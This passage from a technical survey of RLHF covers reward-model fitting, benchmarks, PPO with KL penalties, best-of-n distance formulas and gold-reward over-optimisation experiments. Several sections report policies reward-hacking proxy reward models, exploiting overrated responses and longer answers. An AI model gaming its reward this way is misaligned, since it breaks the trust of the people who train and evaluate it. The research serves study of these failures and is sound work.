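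To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. If $\mu(a)$ and $s^2(a)$ are the mean and variance of that distribution, the share of the variation that the responses themselves explain is

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s^2(a)]}.$$

They tried this on Anthropic data in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With normally distributed scores, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without using labels for which half each pair came from.

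The conflict also affected ordinary reward models. The team scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness pairs alone. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. For one version of the distributional model, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the mean reduced the share of prompts where it preferred the harmful response from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. These figures come from scoring prepared pairs, and the experiment did not train a policy against the reward models.

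Disagreement among annotators is easier to detect than to attribute to particular groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden groups of annotators. For example, if half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Complete rankings would distinguish the two populations.

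### Ties and context effects

The Bradley–Terry formula gives no probability to a tie, so developers drop tied pairs or count them as half a win for each response. The formula also assumes that a response has the same score whatever its opponent and whichever side of the screen it appears on. Bansal and colleagues found mismatches between grades and choices, which suggests that the setting can change an annotator's standard. A team can measure position effects by showing the same pair in both orders, and look for opponent effects by checking whether a response's estimated score changes when it faces different opponents.

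### Whether the right order is enough

If optimisation needs only the right order, as Sun and colleagues argue and as is true of best-of-n, a reward model can be useful even if the Bradley–Terry probabilities are wrong. Their condition, order consistency, is that for any two responses with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and learned rewards $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$,

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

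Nobody observes the true rewards, so Sun and colleagues connect the condition to agreement with labels. They assume that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in true reward grows. Both the logistic and the Gaussian curve satisfy this assumption. They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the labels must also rank most pairs of responses in their true order.

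The guarantee is weak for realistic data. With both of its error parameters at 0.05, the theorem requires the reward model to agree with 99.75% of the labels and annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. Even then, it guarantees the correct order for only about 75% of pairs. The 73% to 77% agreement in the OpenAI projects falls well short of these conditions.

The assumption also rules out cyclic preferences, which have no true order to recover, and the 60/40 example. In that example, majority votes give the order A, B, C, so the assumption implies that annotators choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose B over C. In fact, they choose A over C 60% of the time and B over C 100% of the time. Sun and colleagues' argument therefore removes the need for a logistic curve but still requires a single ranking that explains everyone's choices.

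If only the order matters, a reward model doesn't have to be trained on score differences. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are the reward. When pairs are chosen uniformly, the chance of beating a random opponent is the Borda count again, so the classifier would also rank B first in the 60/40 example.

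They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and two Anthropic data sets. Gold reward models supplied the labels, and they measured how much each learned reward model improved gold reward when it picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong.

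The simulated annotators in these experiments made mistakes according to a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the experiments do not test what happens when the model's assumptions fail. The classifiers' advantage shows that another fitting method can work better even on data that suit the Bradley–Terry formula. This advantage may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, because the reward models here were small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input.

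Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Gold reward models made these comparisons, however, and people may find them harder.

### Comparing responses without separate scores

A general preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent a cycle of preferences exactly because it doesn't have to give each response its own score. But without those scores, there is no highest-scoring response to train a policy towards.

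Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to Munos and colleagues, offers a different target. It looks for a policy $\pi^*$ whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\, y' \sim \pi}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right] \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

In the cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two times in three to one that always gave C. In the 60/40 example, the solution is to always give A, which 40% of annotators rank last. Nash learning handles intransitive preferences, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one group of people against another.

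The method also requires more computation. A scalar reward model can pick the best of 16 responses with 16 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 120. A learned preference model is also still a proxy, and it may be wrong about responses unlike its training data.

### Accuracy, calibration and shortcuts

Held-out accuracy, the usual test of a fitted reward model, is the share of unseen pairs in which the response people chose gets the higher score. It doesn't account for the size of the gap between the two scores, so misranking a pair by a small margin counts as much as misranking it by a large one.

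Calibration tests whether the gaps between reward scores are the right size. Developers group pairs of responses by predicted probability and check how often people chose the higher-scoring response. If people chose it less often than predicted, the gaps are too large, as they were for Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models before rescaling.

Good overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out. In the 60/40 example, the predicted win rate of each response matches its observed rate exactly, yet the prediction for every pair is wrong by 18 percentage points. In the cycle, the model predicts 50% for every pair, and the response shown first wins half the time if the display order is random. Checking calibration separately for particular kinds of pairs is more informative.

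The same approach can reveal shortcuts such as length. Suppose people choose the longer response in 60% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would reach 60% accuracy, which might look respectable for noisy labels. But its accuracy would be 100% on pairs where the longer response won and 0% on pairs where the shorter one did. Another test is to pad a response with sentences that add no information and see whether its score rises.

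Larger reward models may rely less on length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, using each to train the same policy with the same recipe. With the smallest, the policy tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while with the largest, answer lengths stayed much more stable. The largest also led to the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests.

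A reward model can also make the right choice for a bad reason. Scalar models give no reasons, but generative reward models write a critique of both responses before choosing one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with those of human annotators. They found correct choices with flawed critiques at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for the task. A model can often guess correctly because there are only two options. The rates are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched the critiques, a method that was around 90% accurate on 49 hand-labelled examples.

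### Reward-model benchmarks

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on a common set of prompts. RewardBench, the first to become widely used, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because most of its prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, which reduces the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. About 70% are previously unreleased requests from real users. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, which could inflate the apparent link between scores on the benchmarks and scores on those tests.

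Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The best model in the published results averaged 84% overall but scored only 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

The ties portion covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose it gives "red" 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0. The order is acceptable, but the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy optimised against these scores would gain more reward by always answering "red" than by replacing "brown" with "green".

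### Whether accuracy predicts the result of optimisation

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model selects responses in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven language-model tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selections was 0.87. With only 16 responses per prompt, there are few chances for unusual text that the reward model overrates to appear, so the result may not hold under heavier optimisation.

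The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The team reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so that the comparison would not penalise a reward model whose policy improved and then collapsed.

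*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the weak link. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of those below it. If all of the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score, training improves the policy slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The reward variance is the variance of the score over responses drawn from the policy for one prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum time tenfold.

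They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing data set. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold rewards without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

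| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the data set's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, data set's responses only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward with squeezed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its rewards improved the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come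 from a handful of reward models, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is not a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

Low variance makes training slow, whereas low accuracy is more closely tied to over-optimisation. As training continued, the gold reward of policies trained on a proxy levelled off sooner than that of policies trained on the gold reward, and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. Reward models that were accurate on the data set but not on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. In a further experiment with public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched base models.

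In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show why some ranking mistakes matter more than others. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes the log-weight of a response $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - V)$, where $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response with reward 0.5 half the time, an excellent one with reward 1 1% of the time, and responses with reward 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.26, so the rate is 0.12 for the mediocre response and 0.0074 for the excellent one. Training therefore favours the mediocre response at first. If the proxy mistakenly gave the mediocre response a reward of 0, the excellent response would gain weight fastest, so the error would help.

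In this analysis, errors on responses the policy almost never gives have little effect, at least over a limited training time. Shang and colleagues used these results to weight ranking mistakes by their likely harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Other comparisons also find that benchmark scores are unreliable guides to training:

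- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies after training.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* finds that a higher RewardBench score need not bring a better ArenaHard result, and attributes more of the difference to how easily a policy can exploit each reward model.
- *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.
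- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its own ranking of reward models with the ranking of the results they produce. The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two older personalised benchmarks but still low. All the published coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six models, so the sample was probably very small.

An average over benchmark pairs is also a poor measure of how accurately a reward model ranks the best responses, where optimisation concentrates. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model.

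## Optimising against the score and measuring the distance moved

The two standard ways to optimise against a reward model are best-of-n sampling, which selects among the reference policy's responses, and PPO, which trains the policy itself. Both raise the proxy reward and move the distribution of responses away from the reference policy.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n samples n independent responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. The optimised policy is the distribution of these selected responses, and n is the only setting.

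Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of computation, because the model generates n candidates for every answer, but it works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an example from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 4 answers significantly improved human preference ratings. Choosing the best of 64 beat a policy trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

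### Training with PPO

PPO changes the policy's weights in repeated rounds:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response.
2. For each token, the training code computes the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference policy's probability. It multiplies the difference by a penalty weight $\beta$ and subtracts the result from that token's reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, the penalty is spread over the tokens while the reward model's score arrives only at the end.
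3. A separate network, the value function, predicts how much reward is still to come at each token. If the rewards turn out higher than it predicted, the token gets a positive advantage, and if they turn out lower, a negative one.
4. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. PPO clips these updates: once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion in the favoured direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

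The updated policy then writes the next batch. Over a whole response, the token penalties add up, so the total reward in the version that Stiennon and colleagues used is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

*REBEL* (2024) lists typical PPO settings for summarising Reddit posts: batches of 512, four passes over each batch, clipping at 20% and a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$. At that weight, a response with a log-ratio of 10 nats needs 0.5 more proxy reward to offset its penalty.

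Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to encourage the policy to keep exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of response, and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. Clipping limits only the change from a recent version of the policy, so many small changes can still add up to a large distance from the reference policy. A later section discusses whether the penalty improves true quality.

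### The best policy under the penalty

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a KL penalty, a perfectly trained policy would always give the highest-scoring response. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring response lowers the average reward. In practice, this collapse shows up as repetitive and less fluent text.

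With the penalty, the ideal policy has an exact formula. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Now define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the scaled reward, then dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

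$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The operation is known as exponential tilting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same identity to show that any other policy falls short of the best objective value by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

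In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a short and a long response with probability 0.5 each. If the long response scores 1 and the short one 0, tilting with $\beta = 0.455$ multiplies the odds of the long response by $e^{1/0.455} \approx 9$. This raises its probability to 0.9 and moves the policy 0.368 nats from the reference. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier to about 81, which raises the probability to 0.988 and the distance to 0.63 nats.

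The smaller weights used in practice can tilt the policy extremely strongly towards high-reward responses. With $\beta = 0.05$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A response that the reference policy almost never gives can therefore dominate the ideal policy if the reward model overrates it by a unit or two. Only a response with a reference probability of exactly zero is certain to be excluded.

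Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This view separates two ways training can go wrong: the target $\pi^*$ may be bad because the reward is wrong, or the trained policy may fail to reach it. A real PPO run has limited time, and its network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, so the trained policy is at best an approximation.

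### How far best-of-n moves

A simple formula, derived from the percentiles of the scores, gives the best-of-n policy's distance from the reference policy. No network computes the best-of-n policy's probabilities, so they can't be read off directly.

Each response has a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. We assume that ties never occur and no single response has a noticeable probability. A response drawn from the reference policy is then equally likely to fall at any percentile, so $u$ has density 1 on $[0, 1]$.

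Best-of-n keeps the highest of n independent percentiles. That maximum is below $u$ only if all n are, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$. Since a percentile identifies a response, the log-ratio of the two policies is $\log(n u^{n-1})$, and

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\log u] = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \, du = -\frac{1}{n}.$$

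This gives the usual formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

We can check the answer using OpenAI's explanation that best-of-n is roughly like sampling from the top $1/n$ of responses. A policy that sampled only from that top $1/n$ would have moved $\log n$ nats. Best-of-n sometimes returns a response from below the cut-off, so it moves a little less.

| n | KL distance by the formula (nats) | $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ | Highest possible win rate, $n/(n+1)$ |
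|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

Distance grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds about 4 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

The last column gives the chance that the best-of-n response outscores a fresh response from the reference policy. The bound comes from treating the responses as $n+1$ draws from that policy, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Without ties, the opponent has the highest-scoring draw with probability $1/(n+1)$, and best-of-n wins otherwise. The winner is determined by the reward model's scores, so people may like the best-of-n responses less than the reference policy's even when the win rate is 99.9%.

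### Where the formula overstates the distance

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula, which many studies treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the gap between it and the true value can grow without limit.

Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Best-of-n returns the worse outcome only if all n draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The true distance is

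$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At $n=4$ the true distance is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As $n$ grows, the true distance approaches its upper limit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the formula gives 10 at $n = 60{,}000$. The win rate levels off at 75%, because the best outcome ties with itself half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

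The derivation fails here because each outcome covers half of the percentile range. Once best-of-n almost always returns the better outcome, more samples raise the winning percentile but do not change the response. In general, if the top-scoring response has reference probability $\varepsilon$, the distance levels off near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ once n is well above $1/\varepsilon$.

The formula is accurate when the $n$ draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a billion, the error at $n = 1{,}000$ is at most 0.002 nats. At $n = 60{,}000$ the bound is 7.2 nats, which is too large to be useful, although the actual error may be much smaller. The formula is usually accurate for long answers because they can be worded in many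 ways. It may be less accurate for short factual answers. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already noticeably too high at about 20 samples.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the upper bound to rewards with ties and to infinitely many possible responses. He also states that equality holds when each response has a different score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

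For cases where the formula is loose, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the reference probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that best-of-n returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right) + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the two-outcome example with $n=4$, the estimate is 0.50 nats, much closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. It never exceeds the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true distance. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this, but they have no proof. The estimate can vary a lot between samples when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some batches.

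The correction means that some points on published best-of-n curves may be too far to the right. The actual distance at each point is either equal to the plotted distance or shorter.

### Why the square root of KL is the natural unit

Gao and colleagues write their curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The reason is clearest when the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

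Tilting multiplies the normal density, proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, by $e^{r/\beta}$. Completing the square in the exponent shows that the result is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of $m = \sigma^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions whose means differ by $m$ is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. Rearranging gives the gain in average reward:

$$m = \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

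The gain is $2\sigma$ at a KL distance of 2 nats and $4\sigma$ at 8 nats. Doubling the gain requires four times the KL distance, so the curve of gain against KL flattens from the start, even when nothing is wrong with the reward. Plotted against $d$, the gain is a straight line with slope $\sigma\sqrt{2}$.

No policy can gain more at that distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof, which also follows from the identity for $J(\pi)$ above. Since $J(\pi)$ is at most $\beta \log Z$, and $\log Z = \sigma^2/2\beta^2$ for normal rewards, every policy satisfies

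$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This holds for every positive $\beta$. The right side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$.

Best-of-n comes close to this limit. For normally distributed rewards, the best of 16 gains $1.77\sigma$ on average, against a limit of $1.92\sigma$ at the same distance, and the best of 60,000 gains $4.27\sigma$ against $4.47\sigma$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports a similar result for win rates. When individual responses are very improbable, best-of-n is always within 1 percentage point of the highest win rate any policy could reach at the same distance. The largest shortfall is at $n=2$.

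Mroueh shows that the same ceiling applies whenever the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, with $\sigma$ chosen to match those tails. A better training algorithm can't raise the ceiling at a given distance, because it depends only on how the reward is distributed under the reference policy. Heavier tails can allow larger gains in proxy reward at the same distance.

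Bai and colleagues found that the average proxy reward was roughly linear in $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ throughout training, a result that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained. The calculation for a normal distribution makes this relationship unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that PPO must follow it, because a trained policy can fall any distance below the ceiling and that distance can change during training. The calculation also concerns only the reward being optimised, so it gives no lower bound on the gold reward.

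### Estimating the distance and the reward

Researchers estimate a trained policy's KL distance by averaging the log-ratio over a sample of the policy's own responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each response needs only one pass through each network.

A single log-ratio can be negative even though the KL divergence cannot. In the two-response example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the long response has a log-ratio of 0.59 and the short one has a log-ratio of −1.61. Their average, weighted by those probabilities, is the true KL divergence of 0.368 nats, and the standard deviation of one sample is 0.66. An estimate from 100 samples would therefore have a standard error of about 0.07, which is large relative to the divergence.

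For best-of-n, the formula gives the distance, so only the average gold reward at each n remains to be estimated. *WebGPT* (2021) gives a way to estimate the whole curve of reward against n from one pool of responses. This takes much less compute than the obvious method, which repeats best-of-n many times at each n and generates n new responses each time.

Draw $N$ responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. Imagine every possible subset of size n. The response at rank $i$ is the best in a subset when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ subsets. Averaging over all subsets gives the estimate

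$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gold reward of the response at rank $i$. Each subset is a fair example of a best-of-n draw, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 1, 3, 4 and 2. For $n=1$, all four get equal weight, and the average gold reward is 2.5. For $n=2$, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 2.83. For $n=3$, they are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, which gives 2.5. For $n=4$, only the top-ranked response counts, which gives 2. Four responses are therefore enough to show the average gold reward rising and then falling as $n$ increases.

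As $n$ approaches $N$, the estimate depends on fewer responses, so researchers average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for both proxy and gold rewards at every $n$ below their maximum. The WebGPT team had no gold model and instead scored the responses with a second reward model, trained on separate data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$, but the team expected them to become too optimistic at larger $n$, once selection began to favour responses that both reward models overrated.

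### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

A KL divergence of ten nats from the reference policy represents a very different amount of optimisation under PPO than under best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n policies at the same average proxy reward. Human labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the reference policy in KL. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n to make the same progress.

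KL distance counts every change in the probabilities, whether or not it affects the reward. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{scores}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{responses, given their scores}).$$

The average reward depends only on the distribution of scores, so changing which responses the policy prefers among those with equal scores cannot raise it. Best-of-n and exact tilting make no such changes, because they favour responses only according to score. PPO can make them, because it updates a network whose weights affect many responses at once, and some of the resulting changes may have no effect on the score.

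If a policy learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses once in a thousand answers, and changes nothing else, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 6.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same distance at about n = 2,700. If the phrase doesn't affect the reward model's score, the proxy reward stays the same. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a very small but well-aimed change to a policy alters its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

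Even methods that choose only by score can have different win rates at the same KL distance. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses one at a time and stops at the first whose reward reaches a threshold. If a share $w$ of responses passes, the KL distance is $\log(1/w)$ and the win rate is $1 - w/2$. To match the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, the threshold must admit 53% of responses, which gives a win rate of 74%, while best-of-4 can reach 80%. But rewind-and-repeat needs only 1.9 draws on average instead of four, so which method is more efficient depends on whether KL distance or computation is more limited.

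The same trade-off applies to PPO. OpenAI reported that in its early projects, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach that distance. Best-of-n gains more reward per nat, but PPO needs much less compute at large distances. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO's KL distance without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n.

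Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, though it gives clean trends within any one method. They suggest using the proxy reward instead, since reinforcement learning and best-of-n both try to increase it directly. The two methods look much more alike when measured this way.

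## Measuring gold reward against KL distance

The theory in the previous section gives an upper limit on the proxy reward a policy can gain at a given KL distance, but it does not predict the gold reward, so researchers have to measure it. Gao and colleagues first did this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series, and many later studies have copied their experimental design.

### The gold-reward experiment

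Gao and colleagues worked in the same setting as InstructGPT, with prompts asking for a broad range of language tasks. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had fitted to human rankings. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without noise. The team held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance and did not follow the trends.

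Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. After fine-tuning the policy on human demonstrations, the team optimised it against a proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty. They recorded the proxy and gold rewards as the KL distance grew. Both rewards start from zero, and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

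The gold model has to be much more capable than the proxy for the experiment to resemble real training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small proxy imitates a large gold model as a large reward model imitates people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels for proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but switched to GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI language model, for proxies of about 3 billion, which needed a stronger judge. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy was half the size of their gold model, so the analogy is weakest at that end of their range.

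The measured curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest reward from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", the usual answer, which had a gold reward of 0.48. The proxy's top response out of 100 was about a tornado. It had a higher proxy reward, 0.90, but a gold reward of −0.34. The top response out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

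### Two formulas for the curve

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the average gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. They can also depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on. The next section discusses what they might mean.

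For best-of-n, multiplying out the formula gives $\alpha\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}} - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$. The gain grows with the square root of the KL distance, like the proxy reward in the normal case, while the loss grows in proportion to the distance itself, so the loss must eventually overtake the gain. In the reinforcement learning formula, the loss is $\beta d \log d$, which grows only a little faster than $d$, so the decline is more gradual.

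The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at very small distances. Its slope is

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d,$$

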